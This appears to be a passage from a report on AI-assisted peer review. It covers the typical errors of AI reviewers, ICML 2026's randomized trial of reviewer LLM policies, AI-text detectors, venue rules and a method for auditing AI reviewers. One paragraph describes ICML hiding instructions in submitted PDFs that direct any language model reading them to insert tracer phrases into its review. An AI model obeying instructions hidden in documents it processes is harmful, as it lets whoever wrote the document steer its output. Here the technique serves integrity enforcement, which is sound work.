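By these figures, OpenAIReview made about eleven good criticisms and eight poor ones per paper, while the CMU tool made about three good ones and one poor one. Recall was almost the same for both, so the human reviewers had made hardly any of OpenAIReview's extra criticisms. An AI meta-reviewer judged the precision, and it rates criticisms more generously than the scientists do, so both tools probably made more poor criticisms than these figures suggest.

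Newer models may make the important points in a review even harder to pick out, because they can produce much longer lists of mostly well-founded points, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Guo's test.

### Saying that something is missing when it is there

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on future air quality in China had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution. The paper describes the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Gemini 3.0 Pro claimed that a paper on a powerful new MRI scanner did not explain how the authors had made their images. The paper does explain this, but not under a separate heading.

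Kim and colleagues blame the agents' limited memory. When the files an agent has read no longer fit into the text it can process at once, it replaces the earlier material with a summary and loses details. This is plausible for the largest submissions, one of which had 8,285 code files. But half of the papers had 18 code files or fewer, and the main text averaged only 8,820 words, which these models can easily hold. In the MRI example, the agent seems more likely to have scanned the headings without reading the text under them. Running the agents again on the main text alone would show how much of the problem comes from overloaded memory.

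Sometimes the agent has a different version of the files from the public one. GPT-5.2 complained that data files were missing from one submission. One scientist found them all in the archive, but a second found that they were empty in the bundle supplied for the review and complete on the authors' public code page, so the agent was right about the files it had received. Agents also misread equations and tables. The AAAI-26 system got some of them wrong even though it received each paper both as a PDF and as converted text.

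Agents make similar errors when reading figures. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a bar chart had no error bars, but the chart showed them as small grey lines. For the same paper, it gave the best threshold as 0.4, although the curve peaked at 0.3.

The quotations that agents supply as evidence can show that a paper contains a mistake, but not that something is missing from the rest of the paper. In the air-quality example, the agent quoted one sentence from the main text that did not mention a correction. Before accepting that something is missing, a reader should search the paper and its supplement for it under several names.

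Human reviewers misread papers at least as often as agents do. In Du and colleagues' data, misreading was slightly more common in human reviews than in reviews by models from early 2024, and King and Worthington's more recent error counts also suggest that it is not mainly an AI problem. An agent's misreading may still take longer to detect if it comes with a detailed argument.

### Weak judgement of novelty and importance

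One author at AAAI-26 wrote that the AI review raised almost all the necessary concerns but leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" and did not weigh which issues mattered most.

A review of the MRI paper suggests one way agents misjudge what is important. The paper's main contribution is the engineering of the scanner, but it devotes a lot of space to safety tests on volunteers. One scientist estimated that 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's review was about safety, and said the human reviewers had recognized that part of the paper as filler. The agent seems to have judged each subject's importance by how much space the paper gave it.

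Yang and colleagues measured what reviewers pay attention to. They took the human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions and reviews by Gemma 3 27B, an open model without tools, and split them into individual weaknesses and questions. They then had Gemma write new reviews of 600 of the papers, using a prompt that stressed expert reviewers' concerns, such as the importance of the problem, the theoretical contribution and robustness. The table gives results for these 600 papers.

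| | Human reviewers | Gemma 3, ordinary prompt | Gemma 3, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about a paper's ideas, contribution or limits | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Weaknesses of this kind that also give explicit reasoning, as a share of all weaknesses | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt only slightly changed what Gemma criticised, but it more than tripled the share of weaknesses that were both high-level and explicitly reasoned. So a well-argued criticism is weak evidence that the reviewer picked an important problem. The prompt also made Gemma's questions less useful for revising the paper.

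These results come from a fairly weak model, which also labelled the weaknesses and questions. Its labels agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa was 0.54 for whether a weakness was high-level and 0.31 for whether it gave reasons). Most of the differences under the ordinary prompt were in the same direction when the labels came from Qwen3, which agreed better with people.

More capable models still have this weakness. The AAAI-26 system, which ran on GPT-5, caught planted errors about a paper's significance least often. Its instructions to ignore preprints probably contributed, because AI researchers usually publish their work as preprints first.

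It is harder to say how much better human reviewers are. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed on a criticism's significance only about 60% of the time, so some complaints about an AI reviewer's judgement must reflect ordinary disagreement. Readers can at least check whether a review names the closest earlier work and explains how the paper differs from it. Without that, a verdict of "novel" or "incremental" from either a person or an AI is hard to assess.

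### Long reviews and repeated points

All three models in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* wrote much longer reviews than people did. The table gives the average number of words per review.

| Reviewer | ICLR 2026 | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 913 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 992 |
| Human reviewers | 454 | 550 |

The models filled in the ICLR form one field at a time but wrote each journal review in one go, which probably explains much of the difference between the two columns. When Żurawicki and colleagues had GPT-5 write conference reviews from a single prompt, the reviews averaged 1,449 words, compared with 532 for human reviews. Length therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and developers can reduce it. ScholarPeer's reviews, for example, were shorter than the human ones.

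Longer reviews cover more of a paper's weaknesses. For ICLR papers, GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had listed, while one human reviewer raised 27% of those listed by the others. But when each review was limited to the number of weaknesses a typical human reviewer lists, GPT-5 did about as well as a person, so its advantage came from making more points rather than choosing better ones.

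AI reviews are also harder to read than human ones. Żurawicki and colleagues used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text. Human reviews scored 39.1, GPT-5's 21.3 and DeepSeek-V3's 13.7. Reviews submitted to ICLR have also become harder to read, with scores falling from 43.6 in 2018 and earlier to 34.3 in 2025. Żurawicki and colleagues suspect this is because more reviewers use language models.

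Extra length can hide a review's main point. GPT-5.2 opened its review of the MRI paper with six paragraphs on biological effects. Kim and colleagues estimate that a tenth of the text would have been enough to ask the authors to soften their safety claims.

Some of the agents' criticisms also didn't say what the authors should do. Kim and colleagues' agents had to write a claim followed by evidence, a format with no place for a remedy, which probably explains why this result differs from the finding that models nearly always recommend an action. Every criticism from the CMU Paper Reviewer now comes with a suggested change to the text or code, which should mostly solve this problem, though the suggestions can be wrong.

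Repetition is visible only when several AI reviews of the same paper are compared. One paper presented NequIP, a model of the forces between atoms, and reported that it did better with 133 training examples than a rival did with 133,500. All three agents criticised this comparison. Kim and colleagues consider the underlying concern identical, but that is true only of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which both called for training the two models on equal amounts of data. GPT-5.2 instead objected that some test examples might be near-copies of training examples. An editor who merges similar criticisms has to read them closely to avoid losing such a point. When three agents do make the same criticism, that is not much better evidence than one agent making it.

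### References and quotations

Current systems with web search seem to invent references only rarely, although language models are notorious for it. When Biswas and colleagues checked references from the AAAI-26 reviews, an automatic tool from GPTZero marked eight as uncertain and two as fake. They looked up all ten by hand and found that every work existed, including the two marked as fake, one of which was a technical manual.

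In Żurawicki and colleagues' study, most models without web search gave no formal references, so they avoided the problem of invented ones. The exception was OpenReviewer, a small model trained on human reviews. The researchers could verify only a third of its references, but they could verify only 35% of those in human reviews. Many of the failures must therefore come from gaps in the databases or careless formatting, so the low figure is only weak evidence that OpenReviewer invented references.

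The AAAI-26 check covered only whether the cited works existed, and a real reference can still fail to support the point it accompanies. Five of the comments in Kim and colleagues' study report wrong or invented quotations from the paper under review. A reader can find these in seconds with a text search, but has to open a cited work to find out whether it supports the criticism.

Agents also criticize papers using evidence that was published later. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a 2024 study to dispute the results of a 2022 paper. Kim and colleagues regard this as a side effect of testing agents on old papers, and it should rarely happen with new submissions. It still matters in testing, because criticism based on later work can make an agent look more perceptive than it would be in practice. The CMU Paper Reviewer can filter its references by date.

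### Generic remarks and indiscriminate praise

Generic remarks, which gave models low diversity scores in AAAR-1.0, seem to be mainly a fault of weaker models. Żurawicki and colleagues counted how often a review refers to a specific part of the paper, such as a figure, table, section or equation. Human reviews did so 2.26 times on average and GPT-5's 2.47 times, but those by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 12B averaged below one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* still lists generic criticism among the weaknesses of AI reviews, but GPT-5's ICLR reviews were more fine-grained than the human ones on that paper's own measure of detail.

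The number of times a review refers to parts of the paper is easy to inflate. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 4.96 such references per review, and a more detailed prompt raised the count for every model, by up to 5.5 times. GPT-5 discussed the mathematics in 76% of its reviews, compared with 43% of human reviews, and did so for about two thirds of the papers where the human reviewer had not. This may be useful scrutiny, or GPT-5 may tend to discuss mathematics with little regard to whether it matters for the particular paper.

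Stronger models are much less likely to praise papers regardless of quality. Llama 4 Scout gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03, and Qwen3-VL's averages for the two groups differed by only 0.09 points. GPT-5 was still generous, averaging 6.8 overall compared with 4.3 for human reviewers, but it scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones. The gap for human reviewers was 1.53 points.

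The latest models can instead be too harsh. In Guo's small sample, Claude Opus 5.5 was much harsher than the human reviewers. An author who uses a current model is therefore more likely to need to discount its severity than its praise.

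## Deciding what to hand to an AI reviewer and how to check it

An editor who knows the usual faults of AI reviews still has to decide what to use them for. A mediocre AI review does little harm if the author is free to ignore it, but it could do a lot if it helps get the paper rejected. An AI review with more authority should have better evidence behind it, because fewer people can correct its mistakes.

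### Five roles in order of authority

| Role | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private check before submission | Authors find most of the criticisms correct | Wasted time, or a leak of unpublished work |
| Help for a human reviewer | A randomized trial in which the reviews become more accurate, not just longer | The reviewer adopts the model's opinion |
| Extra labelled review | Counts of serious faults found and false alarms on the venue's own papers | More work for authors and area chairs |
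| Replacement for one reviewer | A trial that compares whole panels with and without an AI member | One blind spot affects every paper |
| Accept-or-reject decision | Better decisions than a committee makes, even when authors try to game the model | Nobody is answerable for a mistake |

The evidence is already good enough for authors to use AI reviewers to check their own drafts privately. Authors at ICML and STOC found real errors this way, and authors can ignore any criticism that is wrong. They should use a service that doesn't train on their text or keep it for long.

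There is less evidence on using AI to help a human reviewer. In the ICLR 2025 trial, feedback from a model led more reviewers to revise their reviews, but nobody measured whether their criticisms became more accurate. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of a paper before reading AI feedback, so that the model's opinion doesn't anchor theirs. This seems sensible and adds no work, although they didn't test it.

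AAAI-26 is the example to follow for adding an extra review that is labelled as AI-generated. Before the conference, AAAI (2025) promised that the AI reviews would not replace human reviewers, include scores or trigger automatic decisions. A venue that wants to try this should adopt the same conditions and run the checks described below.

Replacing a reviewer with an agent is a much bigger step. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recommend panels of two people and one agent, but they recombined existing reviews rather than running such panels. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote the 76,139 reviews behind its 2026 decisions, or about four each, so a careless human reviewer usually affects only a few papers. If one model reviews every paper, its blind spots affect the whole conference.

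No current evidence supports letting a model decide which papers to accept. In Verma's test, even the two strictest models, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two thirds of papers from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter. Guo's results show that newer models can be too harsh, so an author's chances would depend on which version the venue used.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

Many conferences now allow reviewers limited help from AI. At ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the outcome for authors. The conference's conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models at all. Its permissive policy let them use the models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

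For 29.4% of the main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Of the other 16,877 papers, the researchers randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban and compared them with the rest.

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
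| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. Reviews were about 7% longer when the conference allowed limited use, which may explain part of the higher rating, since adjusting for length halves the gap.

The researchers also randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who would accept either, and compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, but area chairs rated them no higher.

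In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for possible criticisms or having the model draft part of the review. Those who explained why they broke the rules mostly mentioned their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed.

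### What a null effect shows when reviewers break the rules

The experiment compares two policies and shows fairly clearly that allowing limited help from a language model made almost no difference to average scores or decisions. It is weaker evidence about how using a language model affects a review, because many reviewers used one despite the ban and some reviewers under the permissive policy didn't.

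Suppose permission to use a language model leads a share c of reviewers to use one when they otherwise would not have, and using one changes a reviewer's score by e points on average. The average scores of reviewers with and without permission will then differ by c × e. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points, so the largest value of e that fits the data is 0.071 ÷ c.

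- By the reviewers' own account, use rose from 22.5% to 91.5%, so c is 0.69 and e is at most about 0.10 points.
- Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 48.2% of the randomized reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. This makes c only 0.128, and e could be as high as 0.55 points.

A difference of a tenth of a point hardly matters on a six-point scale, but half a point could easily decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. The true difference is probably between the two. Pangram can't detect that a reviewer asked a model to explain a method if the reviewer then wrote the review alone. The survey figures may overstate the change because they include people who had chosen their policy.

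An average near zero could also result from increases for some papers and decreases for others. The experiment didn't test reviews that a model writes by itself. A chair can still conclude that choosing between a ban and limited help is unlikely to shift acceptance rates much, and base the choice on other grounds, such as confidentiality or what authors want.

### Undisclosed AI reviews

The best-known figure on undisclosed use, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, comes from the company that makes Pangram. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company ran its EditLens model on all the conference's reviews. EditLens sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

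The company tested how often EditLens mislabels human writing by running it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, it labelled none of the more than 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated and only 12 as AI-edited. Zero in 10,000 means the true rate of that first error is probably below 3 in 10,000, or about 23 of the 75,800 reviews in 2026, so mislabelled human reviews can't explain the 21%.

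But the 2022 reviews don't include any that a person wrote and a language model then polished, which are the hard cases. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares EditLens with a second detector on a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Share of reviews classed as | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

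Both detectors find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, so that claim is much safer than the 21% figure. Emi takes the higher scores in fully AI-generated reviews as proof that reviewers let the model judge the paper. The scores could also be higher because reviewers who are lenient or short on time are more likely to use AI.

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how many reviews are LLM-written but too unreliable to justify accusing individual reviewers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calculates that, across the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. ICLR (2025) therefore used detectors only to flag suspicious reviews and left area chairs to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.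 Requiring this evidence also rightly bases punishment on carelessness, which can do as much damage in a human-written review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tried to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers hid instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. The chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was about 1 in 10,000. ICML caught 506 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers as a result.

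That is fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban. In the survey, which left out people the organisers had already caught, 22.5% admitted to using AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only careless reviewers who paste in a model's output. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

### What venues allow

Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues in May 2026.

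| Policy on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The conferences that allow some uses mostly permit help with language. The journals focus more on confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 with partial rules forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

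Some newer rules require evidence of how reviewers used AI. ICLR 2027's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who writes or edits a review with a language model to submit their original assessment and their exchange with the model. Chairs can then compare the original with the final version. A reviewer could still have a model write the "original", which ICLR forbids but will struggle to detect. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, lets reviewers use AI as an aid if they disclose that use, check the AI's analysis and judge the paper themselves.

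NeurIPS goes further in its 2026 experiment by logging everything that participating reviewers exchange with the model. These logs are much better evidence than a detector's estimate, though they can't show whether a reviewer also used another tool. The experiment appears to have no published results yet.

### A procedure for checking an AI reviewer

Published results come from tests on other papers, with other prompts and often older models, so a venue should test the exact system it plans to use. The following test is small enough for one conference or a group of journals to run.

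1. Take 60 recent submissions to the venue, half accepted and half rejected, with their human reviews. Get the authors' consent, and avoid older papers whose reviews or decisions the model may remember.
2. Plant one serious error in a copy of each paper. Two experts should confirm that a reviewer ought to mention it. In the AAAI-26 benchmark, both auditors thought so for only 22 of 35 errors, so it may take about 95 attempts to get 60 good ones.
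3. Run the AI reviewer on the altered and the original copies. Count an error as caught only if the same objection is missing from the review of the original.
4. Repeat the runs five times on 20 of the papers.
5. For 15 of the unaltered papers, have two experts score every criticism as correct, wrong or unclear, and as important or minor. Mix in the human reviewers' criticisms, in the same format and without names.

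If the system catches 42 of the 60 errors, its catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a poor system but not to choose between two good ones.

Running an AI reviewer on unaltered papers shows how many false alarms it raises. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with 15 papers each from astrophysics and machine learning. Most of the systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, but three had rates of 11.5% to 22.7% on the machine learning papers. These rates count only criticisms that the judges found clearly false, not ambiguous ones.

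The false-alarm rate can also be misleading. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the machine learning papers instead of 131, and 9 were false instead of 12. The rate rose from 9% to 13%, even though authors would have had fewer false criticisms to deal with. Testers should therefore report the number of false alarms per paper as well as the rate.

An AI reviewer can miss an error in one run and catch it in another. In Son and colleagues' test, one run of o3 caught 18.4% of the errors and four runs together caught 37.8%. If each run had the same independent chance of catching each error, four runs would have caught about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴). The model kept missing many of the same errors, so repeated runs don't replace a second reader.

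Expert scoring takes the most time. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, scientists needed just under ten minutes to score each criticism. At that rate, if the system makes 20 criticisms per paper, scoring all 300 from 15 papers would take each expert almost 50 hours, plus the time for the human criticisms. If 45 of the 300 are wrong, the error rate is 15%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater, because a model that misunderstands a paper tends to make several related mistakes.

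The venue should set its pass marks before it sees the results. It should also repeat the test, or at least a smaller version of it, whenever the model changes, because a new version can be much harsher or more lenient than the last, as Guo found with Claude Opus.

### What 20 criticisms cost to read

Suppose an AI review contains 20 criticisms and each has a 15% chance of being wrong, which is close to the error rates the scientists found for agents. On average, three criticisms will be wrong, and the reader won't know which. If errors are independent, only about 4% of such reviews (0.85²⁰) contain no wrong criticisms, so authors and area chairs can't safely skip checking them.

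At ten minutes each, checking the review's 20 criticisms takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, slightly more than the three hours Arbuzov and colleagues assume for writing a whole human review. About a third of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were minor, and at that rate only 11 or 12 of the 20 would be both correct and important. The total checking time works out to about 17 minutes for each of those.

Authors who have to answer every point spend more time. If each reply takes another 15 minutes, 20 replies add five hours, including 45 minutes on criticisms that are wrong. The review may have cost less than a dollar to generate. For a conference the size of AAAI-26, with 22,977 papers, the checking alone, without replies, would take about 77,000 hours, or 38 working years.

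The simplest remedy is to make replies to an AI review optional, as AAAI-26 did. Li, one of the strongest critics of AI reviewing, says he is less worried about AI reviews that authors don't have to rebut. A venue that wants replies could cap the review at five criticisms, or have the area chair choose the few that need an answer. The second option takes area chairs' time, but authors would only have to answer criticisms that a person has judged worth answering.

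### The case for wider use

Supporters of AI reviewing point to the failings of human review. King and Worthington list low agreement between reviewers, missed errors, long delays and self-serving conduct. They found AI reviews better than those of paid experts and see a chance to publish faster and make reviewing less adversarial, but they also warn of "concerning downsides".

In the ICML survey, 76.3% of reviewers who already use language models said the models saved time, and 76.2% said their reviews got better. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which area chairs saw little or no improvement. Some respondents also argued that unenforceable bans punish only honest reviewers.

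Opinion on official AI reviews is more divided. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% wanted ICML to pilot labelled AI reviews next to human ones, 29.9% were opposed, and the rest were unsure. Most supporters would offer the AI reviews only to authors who ask for them.

### The case for human review without AI

Many opponents object to AI reviews for reasons other than their quality. Li calls peer review a social process in which people's feelings matter as much as the science. Among the ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used a language model, 11.8% said that reviewing is a job for peers, regardless of what machines can do, and so did 22.0% of the area chairs. One reviewer wanted other authors to have someone read their paper and form an opinion of it, as the reviewer would want for their own work.

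Others worry about the effect on peer review as a whole. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that AI reviews are so easy to produce that they will crowd out human judgement within a few rounds of reviewing. Imas adds that checking the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper, and the reading effort described above supports this. Hiemstra (2026) calls AI reviewing "completely insane", even with some 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, and suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead.

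A more accurate model would not answer the objection that authors are owed a human reader, because that objection is about duty. A ban on AI use only partly addresses it. Among the randomized reviewers in the ICML experiment, the ban lowered the share of reviews with detectable AI text from about 65% to 52%, so an author under a ban still can't be sure of getting a review written without AI.

ICML 2026 accommodated both camps by having one policy that permitted AI use in reviewing and another that banned it. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by a reviewer who won an award for reviews written under the permissive policy, defends careful use of AI but also describes a hostile review of the blogger's own paper that a model had almost certainly amplified. Authors could require the ban for their papers, and they did so for 29.4% of submissions. About two thirds of reviewers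 preferred the ban or were willing to accept it, which was enough to meet those requests, at least formally.
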